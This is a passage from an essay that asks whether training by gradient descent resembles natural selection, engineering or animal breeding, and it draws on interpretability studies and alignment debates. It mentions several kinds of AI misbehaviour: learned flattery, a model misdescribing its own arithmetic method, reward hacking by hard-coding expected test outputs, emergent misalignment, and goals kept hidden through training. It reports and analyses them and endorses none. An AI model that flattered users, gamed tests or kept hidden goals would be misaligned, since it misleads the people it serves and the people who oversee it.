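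They are weaker evidence that the process resembles natural selection. Pandey, Wood and Wood call the random starting weights variation and the adjustment of those weights selection. But a network's weights work together and don't compete to leave descendants. On the direct-fit view, the two processes are still alike in that neither needs any knowledge of objects or space to produce an animal or a network that can see.

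The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, also compares training with evolution, but distinguishes it from what an animal learns during its life. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, and they forget gradually. A language model trains on far more text than any person reads, and training it on a new skill can ruin an old one. Buckman therefore proposes that gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, which slowly compressed our ancestors' experience into DNA, and that human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a skill from the text in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

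Buckman infers that the contrasts between human learning and AI training come from a bad analogy and don't necessarily mean that deep learning is inadequate. But Buckman admits that training may build more into a model than evolution built into humans, since language models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby.

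CuriousApe11 held the opposite view, that gradient descent resembles learning within one animal's life more than it resembles evolution. The choice of analogy has limited bearing on whether gradient descent is blind. Buckman describes both evolution and gradient descent as "locally-greedy optimization", meaning that each takes whatever small improvement is available now. A process can be greedy in this sense whether it changes a species over a million years or a single brain over a week.

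### Systems that people grow

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where a plant grows but not its exact form. Similarly, developers choose the architecture, data and training algorithm, and the network's mechanisms emerge from these choices. Amodei concludes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, is urgent because people cannot reliably predict or rule out dangerous behaviour in systems whose workings they don't understand.

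Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a darker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the people who train AI play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. They give the example of squirrels, which have an urge to hide nuts because squirrels that did so survived more winters. Squirrels probably don't know that the nuts will feed them later.

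Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise favours whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour, and infer that AI systems will acquire drives nobody intended. They think this may already have happened with flattery. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and some models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter even when it harms the user. In a forum post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a critic replies that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding, in which people's choices play a larger part.

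### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually has many unrelated functions, so the researchers used a second model that is easier to interpret and approximately reproduces the first one's internal activity. Its 30 million units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced how features affected one another as the model answered a question, then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether its answer changed as they expected.

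When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two pathways in parallel, one that approximates the sum and one that finds its last digit. On the first, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes sums ending in 5. The pathways combine to give 95.

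This arrangement works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out the right one. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. Only the last digit has to be exact, and the method needs no carrying.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when they traced this conversation too, they found the same features behind the answer of 95 as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its ability to add came from whatever circuits backpropagation had produced.

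Interventions show that the last-digit pathway affects the answer. When the team suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the approximate pathway stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as expected if it were adding 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account isn't exact.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works in text that contains no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, which the model correctly predicts as the volume's year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

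These tests show that the features help produce the answers, but not that the description is complete. The readable model is an imperfect copy, and the researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common they are. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found related structure in other language models, where separate groups of neurons handle units, tens and hundreds, and altering one group changes the digit at its position.

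Gradient descent has no foresight, but it can produce a model that plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in each of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Natural selection likewise produced creatures that look ahead, which Dennett calls Popperian.

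### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough to follow throughout its training and to explain almost completely. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. After 112 comes 0, so 100 + 20 is 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

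The trained network represents numbers as rotations. Each unit turns a pointer by a fixed fraction of a circle, k/113, where k is a whole number. Turning the pointer through the angle for a and then the angle for b gives the angle for a + b, and going past a full turn takes care of the wrap-around. The network combines the angles using two identities from trigonometry, in which w stands for 2πk/113:

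cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the basic idea is to represent numbers as rotations and compose them, and that sines and cosines are a way to do this.

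A single rotation speed would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high puts the pointer almost a full turn (112/113) from the correct position, so the wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network used five main values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores about −0.99. If all five values counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

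Nobody wrote the rotations into the network. Nanda and colleagues found them afterwards and tested their account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five main frequencies substantially raised the loss, and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except those five cut an already tiny loss by 70%. This is much stronger evidence than the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it shows that the network needs the rotations and that they are enough for the task.

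The researchers also tracked how the mechanism developed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rotation mechanism grew, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

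The unseen pairs had no influence on training, so the network's eventual success on them cannot explain why the mechanism grew. The likely explanation is weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Rotations give the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation does, so they had an advantage long before they improved the answers to unseen pairs. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never progressed from memorising to answering unseen pairs correctly. Dennett argues in the same way that sex must have had some short-term benefit.

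People's choices still affected the result. The researchers chose weight decay and an architecture with attention, the component that moves information between positions in the input. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention can solve modular addition by methods that don't depend on the trigonometric identities.

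Researchers have since found related mechanisms elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures and also combines them through trigonometric identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained on multiplication turns it into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. This method worked before anyone had a suitable way to see how orderly it was. Earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all the frequencies, which the paper traces to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication.

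### Whether the mechanisms have reasons

For a structure to have a free-floating rationale, it must do something useful, and the process must have produced or kept it because of that use, without any mind having represented the reason. It is not enough that people can make sense of the structure.

The interventions show that a feature is useful, but an experiment on a finished network can't show how the feature arose. Lindsey and colleagues did not follow the last-digit pathway through training, so we can only infer from how gradient descent works that it arose because it improved the model's predictions. That inference is reasonable, but Nanda and colleagues have better evidence of how a feature arose, because they watched the rotations grow as the weights shrank and found that the change depended on a pressure towards small weights.

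It is harder to say whether any mind had represented the reason. Mathematicians have known the trigonometric identities for centuries and could have designed such a network by hand. But nobody had considered them as a reason for these particular weights to have these values, so the rationale for this network seems to have been free-floating until Nanda and colleagues worked it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a less clear case. People wrote most of its training text, and some may have described how to estimate a sum or check its last digit, so the model could have picked up part of its method from them. Its false claim that it carries the 1 is some evidence against this, since a model that had learned its method from a written explanation might be expected to repeat that explanation.

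### Opaque products and blind processes

Much of the discussion of grown systems starts from the fact that developers don't understand what they have made, but this doesn't show that the process was blind. In Rathkopf's imaginary example, a drug company runs a directed search and finds a drug that works, but nobody knows why it works. Amodei lists snowflakes, economies and human evolution among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and these have little in common as processes.

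A blind process can also produce something easy to understand. Anyone can see why the result of the coin-tossing procedure works, because it is two numbers whose product is close to 1. When researchers explained the modular-addition network's rotations in 2023, they did not make its training any less blind. A network's opacity depends on what people know about it, but blindness is a property of the process that made it.

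The case for blindness must therefore rest on the update rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares give evidence for both sides. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters" to produce a required behaviour. But they stress how much information gradient descent gets by computing a gradient for each of billions of parameters. Natural selection gained only a handful of bits per generation and had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA.

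They infer that natural selection and gradient descent will often find different solutions. On their account, genes for genuine friendliness were a simple way to make an animal that looked like a good friend, and natural selection had to favour simple solutions because so few genes were available. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate patterns of conversation, so there is less pressure for it to make a system friendly in order to make it sound friendly.

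Gradient descent can be called blind in the sense that it lacks foresight, like a hiker in thick fog who can feel which way the ground slopes but doesn't know what is in the valley. But it can use the slope in a billion directions at once, which is a great deal of information, so "blind" is misleading if taken to mean that its steps are random.

How much this matters depends on what people want to infer. Amodei's argument for interpretability relies only on the premise that networks are opaque, so it would be just as strong if training were a kind of engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on the premise that training favours whatever improves the measured behaviour now, whether or not the developers wanted it. The gradient's locality supports that premise, but it doesn't settle how far the resulting drives will depart from the developers' intentions, which also depends on how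 well people choose the loss and the data.

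## The view that gradient descent is closer to an engineer

People who think gradient descent is closer to an engineer than to natural selection can point out that its changes are right, or nearly right, before anything tests them. On its first step through the two-weight network, gradient descent raised the first weight twice as far as the second because the first had twice as much effect on the output. Engineers usually work in a similar way, altering a part because of what the change will do for a stated goal, whereas mutations never happen because of the effects they will have.

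### Selection and instruction

Immunologists argued about a similar difference in the 1950s. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular kind of foreign molecule, its antigen. Animals can make antibodies even against artificial chemicals that none of their ancestors met. Gary Cziko's *The Immune System*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, includes a historian's remark that inherited genes seemed unable to explain this variety. It seemed more logical that the antigen acted as a template, shaping the antibody as a mould shapes jelly.

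Jerne, in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), proposed the opposite. According to the summary that Immunopaedia reproduces, an animal's blood already contains a few antibody molecules against every antigen to which it can respond. The antigen merely carries the matching ones into cells, which then make more of them. Lederberg, in *Genes and Antibodies* (1959), distinguished instructive theories, in which the antigen conveys the instructions for making the antibody, from elective theories (now usually called selective), in which the information is present before the antigen arrives. The selective view prevailed, and in 1967 Jerne extended the contrast to the brain in his essay "Antibodies and Learning".

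We can apply Lederberg's test to the two-weight network by keeping the same starting weights and changing the target from 1 to 0. The coin-tossing procedure still produces the same four mutants with the same probabilities, but it now keeps the two it discarded before. The target only selects among changes that didn't depend on it. In gradient descent, the new target changes the error from −0.5 to +0.5, so both gradients change sign and both weights go down by exactly as much as they went up before. There are no alternatives to select from. The example supplies the direction of the change, which puts gradient descent on the side of instruction.

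Gradient descent can be instructive even though the instructive theory of antibodies in immunology turned out to be wrong. Instruction requires some way of turning a bad fit into a correction, and cells have no known way to turn an antigen's shape into a recipe for a protein. Networks have backpropagation, which turns an error in the output into a correction for each weight.

### Whether a guided change can be blind

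The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every process that gains knowledge, including science, works in the same basic way as evolution, by producing variations blindly, testing them, and keeping those that pass. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes building AI on this principle to replace gradient descent. This agrees with the immunologists' contrast, but Campbell might not have accepted that gradient descent is an exception to his claim.

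He knew that people rarely guess at random, but he argued that any knowledge guiding a search must have come from blind variation at some earlier stage. The web page *The Principle of Blind Variation* adopts the same answer. People did work out backpropagation with evolved brains and presumably after some failed attempts. But that history concerns where the guidance came from, and doesn't change how reliably the gradient guides the search now.

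Another way to save Campbell's theory is to stretch the word "blind". *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* disputes a reading in which Campbell counts a computer program as blind whenever its rules of thumb might be wrong, even if nothing in it is random. Gradient descent would be blind in this sense, because a learning rate of 2 sent the output far past the target. Every engineer whose bridge might fall down would be blind too, so we couldn't use the word to tell them apart. Kronfeldner (2010) notes that Campbell and Popper's claim that scientists form hypotheses blindly has caused a lot of confusion.

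Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* describes an idea more precisely, by how probable it was that someone would produce it, how useful it is, and how much anyone knew beforehand about its usefulness. Each of the four mutants had a probability of one in four, whether or not it was useful, and the procedure had no information about any of them until it ran the test. The gradient step was certain to occur, and the gradients predicted its benefit almost exactly.

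That result strongly supports the engineer view, but only for single steps. The network that learned to add on a circle took thousands of steps. Each involved a calculation of its immediate effect, but not an estimate of how useful rotations would be once the network had them. If we apply Simonton's measure to the finished mechanism instead of to one update, the prior knowledge of its usefulness was zero.

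### Two nested loops

CuriousApe11 likened gradient descent to learning within one animal's life. Byrnes (2021) had already worked out a similar analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The analogy compares a person to a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code that trains and runs the program, learning during a person's life corresponds to the training, and an adult corresponds to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take over evolution's role.

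People who predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, often appeal to the speed with which human abilities outgrew biological evolution. Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution had two loops, which ran at very different speeds. In the inner loop, each animal learns throughout its life. In the outer loop, a generation dies and the balance of genes shifts slightly. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the inner loop runs about 1.2 billion times for each turn of the outer one. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans can pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of it reaches their successors, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

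Nobody trains AI like this, because it would be very wasteful. Developers put most of their computation into one large network and keep the result. Pope also describes a two-loop method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, until other researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. Part of Pope's biology is disputed: *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of what passes between generations misleading. Some animals, such as young songbirds, learn from their elders, so the deletion is less complete than Pope suggests, though the difference between the loops would still be very large.

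Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* describes both loops mathematically. The inner loop is ordinary training. The outer loop resets the network after each training run and adjusts the initial weights and the learning rule so that the next run goes better. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and Grimmer argues that evolution is an instance of it.

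Grimmer's model of childhood shows what the outer loop improves. Every time a child fails at a task, there is some chance that it dies at once. Its chance of growing up is therefore the product of its chances of surviving each task. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(chance of surviving childhood) = sum of log(chance of surviving each task)

If a child's chances of surviving three successive tasks are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the chance of surviving all three is about 0.71. Most of the danger comes at the beginning, so evolution favours children who start out fairly competent and improve quickly, not just those who become the most skilled adults. Gradient descent on a single network has no such pressure, because the network can perform badly early in training as long as it keeps improving.

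The nested loops give us good reason to doubt predictions that simply carry over what happened in evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, infer from animal drives that networks will acquire drives nobody intended. Pope objects that an ancient human and a modern one are two separate training runs in two environments, not one trained system moved from the first environment to the second. A network that behaves well in training and badly afterwards would be one trained system in a new environment, and evolution offers little evidence about how often that happens.

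The loops don't justify saying that gradient descent resembles an engineer. Even if gradient descent corresponds to learning during one lifetime, that learning may not work the way an engineer does. Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, for example, learn by a kind of selection inside a single life. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes also mentions a school of psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who think learning plays a smaller role in making the adult mind. If they are right, evolution did more of the detailed work than Byrnes's table suggests.

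Moreover, the engineers in that table are people. Byrnes credits gradient descent with design, but calls it "automated design" and contrasts it with human design. Automated design suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks of every shape and colour. Human design suits learning algorithms, which take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles. An engineer in the full sense would be on the human side.

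### An objective that evolution did not have

Zare argues that evolution produced intelligence with no objective function and no loss landscape. Organisms that held together persisted, which Zare calls a physical consequence, not a reward. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that we have to imagine a goal for evolution before we can compare it to a loss function. If this is right, gradient descent is like an engineer in a way that natural selection isn't, because people give it an objective before it starts.

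Grimmer partly disagrees. In Grimmer's model, a line of descent tends to climb the logarithm of fitness, with some noise, so a theorist can write down an objective for evolution, at least in the model. But the two claims are compatible, because mutation and death happen whether or not anyone computes fitness, just as a river runs downhill whether or not anyone calculates its height. Gradient descent, by contrast, can't take a step until a computer has worked out how the objective depends on the weights.

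Even so, gradient descent uses the objective only through its slope. We can compute both gradients from the error, the weights and the input, so a training program could run from start to finish without ever calculating whether the loss was 0.125 or 0.095. Grimmer makes the related point in a footnote that we can describe learning as a rule applied to new data "with no objective". An engineer who wants a bridge to carry forty tonnes, by contrast, works from the requirement itself, and can tell when a design has met it or when no design could.

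### Full access to the network

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope stress a different advantage in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. If we could observe and modify everything in the brain, they argue, we could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour we wanted. People can do this with a neural network, so Belrose and Pope call networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes".

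The argument is about controlling the network, not understanding it, though critics have often read more into it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, proposes dropping both terms and agreeing on two facts. We can read every weight in a language model and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody could do to a mouse. But if the model answers "apple" and someone asks why it didn't answer "banana", a satisfying explanation might take decades. By contrast, if an airplane tends to pitch left when the air pressure is unusually low, its designers can probably find out why fairly soon. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise describes a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what happens in them.

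Some of that gap has closed since 2023, as the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows, but people closed it by studying networks after training. The gradients that produced the addition circuits were fully available while the circuits formed, but they contained no explanation of how the circuits work.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that evolution had white-box access too, since it worked directly on our architecture. This is true in the sense that a mutation can alter any gene, just as an update can alter any weight. But gradient descent calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss before updating it, while mutations happen without any such calculation. Belrose and Pope's argument depends on this difference, which the objection doesn't remove.

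However, they overstate what the calculation detects. They write that if an AI secretly planned to kill someone, gradient descent would "notice this" and make the plan less likely, because the circuitry behind it could do more useful work. *Some quick thoughts* replies that an AI with almost any goal might still score well in training, so training wouldn't remove the goal. Each side can be right, depending on how the plan affects the loss. If the plan takes up capacity that would reduce the loss in some other use, gradient descent can wear it away. If small changes to the weights behind the plan don't affect the loss, their gradients are zero and that loss gives no reason to change them. An engineer who found such a component would remove it because of what it might do outside the test, but the gradient contains no information about that.

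### Momentum and curvature

Most real training adds something to the plain update rule, and the additions may look like foresight.

One common addition is momentum, which makes the weights behave a little like a heavy ball rolling downhill. For each weight, the program keeps a velocity:

new velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + gradient

new weight = old weight − learning rate × new velocity

We can try this on the two-weight network, with the same starting weights and a learning rate of 0.1. After four steps the output is 1.05, against a target of 1, whereas plain gradient descent would have reached only 0.73. Momentum helps here because the slope kept pointing the same way. The output is now slightly too high, so a plain gradient step would lower both weights. With momentum, the fifth step still raises them, because of the velocity built up in the earlier steps, and the output rises to 1.22.

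The mathematician Yurii Nesterov devised a variant that does look ahead. It measures the slope at the point where the velocity is about to carry the weights, and uses that slope to correct the step. If we switched to it for the fifth step, the output would rise to 1.18 instead of 1.22. The variant uses information about weights the network has never had, but it looks only one step ahead and doesn't compare alternatives.

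Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. A method that uses it fits a bowl to the loss around the current weights and jumps towards the bottom, which sounds like consulting a model. If only the first weight of our network could move, the bowl would match the loss exactly, and one jump would solve the task. With both weights free, the method overshoots. At the starting point, the curvatures are 1 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, and a small change in one weight barely affects the slope for the other. The method divides each slope by its curvature, so it raises the first weight from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. Either change alone would have produced the right output, but together they produce an output of 2, and the loss rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

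The bowl predicted a loss of −0.125 after this jump. The loss is half of a squared error, which can't be negative, so anyone who knew what the number meant would have seen the prediction was impossible. The method's model describes how the loss varies nearby, but not what a loss is or that the two weights are multiplied together.

Some programs guard against such mistakes by trying a step, computing the resulting loss, and shortening the step if the loss is too high. This is the closest these methods come to testing a plan before building, although they test only different lengths of one step. For large networks, calculating the exact curvature usually takes too much computation. Adam, a popular method, instead scales each weight's step using a running average of its past squared gradients. In Grimmer's general formula, a matrix multiplies the gradient before the update. The matrix can change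 the step's direction and length, but it doesn't represent any network beyond that step.

### Starting again

Engineers can abandon a design. Byrnes describes how people set about building flapping-wing machines by studying how animals fly, working out the principles of flight, and testing hypotheses. An engineer who gives up on flapping can switch to fixed wings without a series of small improvements connecting the two designs, and can still use everything learned about lift from the failed machine.

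Gradient descent has to continue from the weights it has, which strongly constrains the result in the two-weight network. Infinitely many pairs of weights multiply to 1, but the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. As long as the steps are very small, training raises the squares of both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the squares stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The only solution with positive weights and that difference is about 0.83 and 1.20, so training ends there. The engineer with the formula chose 0.5 and 2, but could have chosen any other pair that suited some further purpose, such as being easy to remember.

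Heading straight for a goal is sometimes a poor way to reach it. Zare cites experiments by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman (2011) with mazes in which heading for the goal leads into dead ends. A search that rewarded only new behaviour consistently did better than one that rewarded progress towards the goal. An engineer with a map of such a maze would move away from the exit for a while in order to reach it. People can restart gradient descent with new random weights, but the new run uses nothing learned in the old one unless they add it.

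Gradient descent is almost fully like an engineer in one way, which is that it changes each part because of what the change will do for an objective. But it uses only the slope of the objective at the current weights, which predicts the effects of small changes. It doesn't compare designs, and it has no understanding of why one works. The AI company Goodfire is trying to add some of that understanding from outside, through what it calls "intentional design". Its researchers want to use interpretability tools to shape what a network learns from each piece of data, while gradient descent still fits the weights.

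## The view that the people who train networks are the designers

Other developers already shape what a network learns, though less precisely than Goodfire hopes to. This suggests that the people are the designers and gradient descent is their tool. Developers choose the data, the loss and the architecture, decide when to stop training, and test the result. Often they discard it, change something and start again.

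Some of these choices affect the mechanisms inside the network, as weight decay and attention did in the network that learned to add on a circle. Someone who changes such a setting can change the mechanism without knowing what the new one will be.

Gradient descent is more like a camera than a hand tool, since nobody guides the separate changes to a billion weights the way a carpenter guides every cut of a chisel. A photographer chooses the subject, lens and exposure, leaves the rest to light and chemistry, and still counts as the maker of the picture. But a photographer can see at a glance what the picture shows, whereas developers can read every weight in a network and still learn what it does mostly by trying it out. Animal breeders are in a similar position to the developers.

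### Two kinds of breeder

Darwin began the *Origin of Species* with domestic animals and distinguished two ways people change them. In methodical selection, the breeder has a definite aim. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright used to say he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In unconscious selection, people simply keep their best animals and breed from them, with no thought of altering the breed. Darwin's example was two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners had bred them from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either owner of mixing in other sheep, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties.

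The two kinds overlap, because breeders often discover their aims along the way. Darwin thought that nobody would have tried to make a fantail pigeon before seeing a bird with a slightly unusual tail. Fantails now have thirty or forty tail feathers instead of the usual twelve or fourteen, and the first person to favour a bird with a slightly unusual tail can't have had that in mind. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, also found images they had not set out to make.

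AI developers practise both kinds of selection. A team that trains a model to write working code has a definite aim. Flattery looks more like the sheep example, since developers who trained models on users' preferences had no thought of making the models flatter people.

Breeders also get things they didn't select. Darwin observed that they can hardly choose any feature that isn't visible from outside, and that changing one feature tends to change others. Pigeons with short beaks, for example, have small feet. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing trouble. The forum post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* mentions a similar effect in networks, called emergent misalignment. Training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

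### Christiano's analogy

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote in a 2022 post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. He wrote that animal breeding would be a better analogy, and that it supports only a much more tentative conclusion about the dangers of AI.

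Christiano argued that human evolution is poor evidence about what deliberate training will produce, because nobody bred humans for anything. If someone had bred them for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought it quite likely that people would have both traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, he found it plausible that it would break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Even so, he begins the same post by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

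Nobody has run Christiano's experiment on humans, so dogs are the nearest real case. According to the forum post on selective breeding, living alongside people for about ten thousand years has given dogs a strong hormonal response to human faces and smaller adrenal glands than wolves have. Many recent breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression. The post calls this only somewhat reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might decide that humans were inadequate owners and replace them with better ones.

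The post also argues that gradient descent gives developers finer control than breeders have. A breeder must wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example. A language model can also represent the concept of what people want from a companion and describe it in detail, whereas a dog's genome contains nothing like that concept. But the post points out that a model can represent a value without acting on it. For example, a model could memorise its developer's principles word for word and still play a character who rejects them.

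Breeding is a better analogy than natural selection for who sets the goal in training a network. It is no better for how changes arise, because in both cases mutations occur regardless of whether they are useful.

### How far a breeder is a designer

Like an engineer, Sebright had a goal, but he had no model of how a pigeon's skin grows a feather. He could only test a cross by breeding the birds and waiting.

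Developers do somewhat better at testing a plan in advance. Before an expensive training run, they train a series of small networks, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how low the large network's loss will go. These predictions are often close, but they give developers little information about which abilities the network will have at that loss or what mechanisms will produce them.

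Whether a breeder counts as a designer depends on which feature needs explaining. A fantail pigeon has forty tail feathers because breeders liked them. But the tiny hooks that hold each feather together came from natural selection, long before anyone kept pigeons. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add because Anthropic trained it on text containing sums and kept a model that did well. But nobody at Anthropic decided that it should estimate the total on one pathway and find the last digit on another.

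We might compare the developers to a client who commissions a house, describes it in some detail, and rejects the first two drafts. The client deserves some credit for the design, and much of the responsibility if the house is in the wrong place. But the house also has an architect, who knows why the roof stays up. When people train a network, nobody has comparable knowledge of how it works at the time, so giving the developers all the credit would leave much of the design unexplained.

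### From raw text to a written constitution

How much people specify varies from one stage of training to the next. A typical chatbot begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. People collect and filter the text, fix the size and architecture of the network, and choose the loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

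In pretraining, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9. If the loss suddenly jumps, the team can return to a saved copy of the weights and skip the troublesome data. But nobody specifies the grammar, chemistry or arithmetic that the model learns. Almost any regularity in the text helps prediction, so people leave more to the optimizer in pretraining than at any later stage.

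In fine-tuning, the loss function usually stays the same but the data change. The developers assemble conversations in which an assistant answers well, and the model learns to predict the assistant's words. The developers specify good behaviour by example, but the optimizer determines how the model extends those examples to a question that resembles none of them.

In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task several times without example answers to copy, a rule scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more probable. Suppose it tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a simple version of the method, each attempt pushes the weights with a strength equal to its score minus the average. The average here is 0.25, so the strength is +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.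 Dennett's Skinnerian creatures learn in a similar way. People choose the problems and the test, and the model finds its own method. That method may be cheating. On a programming task, for example, a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results also gets full marks.

No simple test can score tact or helpfulness. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the prediction:

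chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The reward model then grades the first network's answers during reinforcement learning. People supplied the comparisons, but no person wrote the rule that turns an answer into a score. Gradient descent fitted that rule too. So the claim that people set the goal is less straightforward here than for the two-weight network, where someone wrote down a target of 1.

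Anthropic also trains its Claude models towards a constitution, a long document that describes the character and values the company wants them to have. In a method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. The rewrites and judgments become training data. According to the forum post on selective breeding, such documents exist partly to put the concept of the intended values into the model's weights.

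Breeders such as Sebright could select pigeons for their feathers, but they couldn't tell the pigeons what the feathers were for. Developers can give reasons in a constitution, and a network that has learned to read can represent those reasons. The developers come closest to being designers in Paley's sense at this stage, because they state what they want and why. They still don't specify which weights will carry it out, and they rely on a trained model to interpret the document.

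### Trial and error in architecture research

People often choose one network architecture over another because it scored better, without knowing why it did. This is true even though they write the architecture in code, which might make it seem like the part of the network they most clearly engineer.

Most language models use an architecture called the Transformer. It contains layers that multiply their input by one set of weights, apply a simple function f to each result, and multiply by another set of weights. A gated layer adds a third set:

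ordinary layer: output = W2 · f(W1 · x)

gated layer: output = W2 · (f(W1 · x) × (V · x))

The multiplication sign in the middle multiplies each number on the left by the number in the same position on the right. When f gives zero for some number, the gate at that position is closed and nothing passes through.

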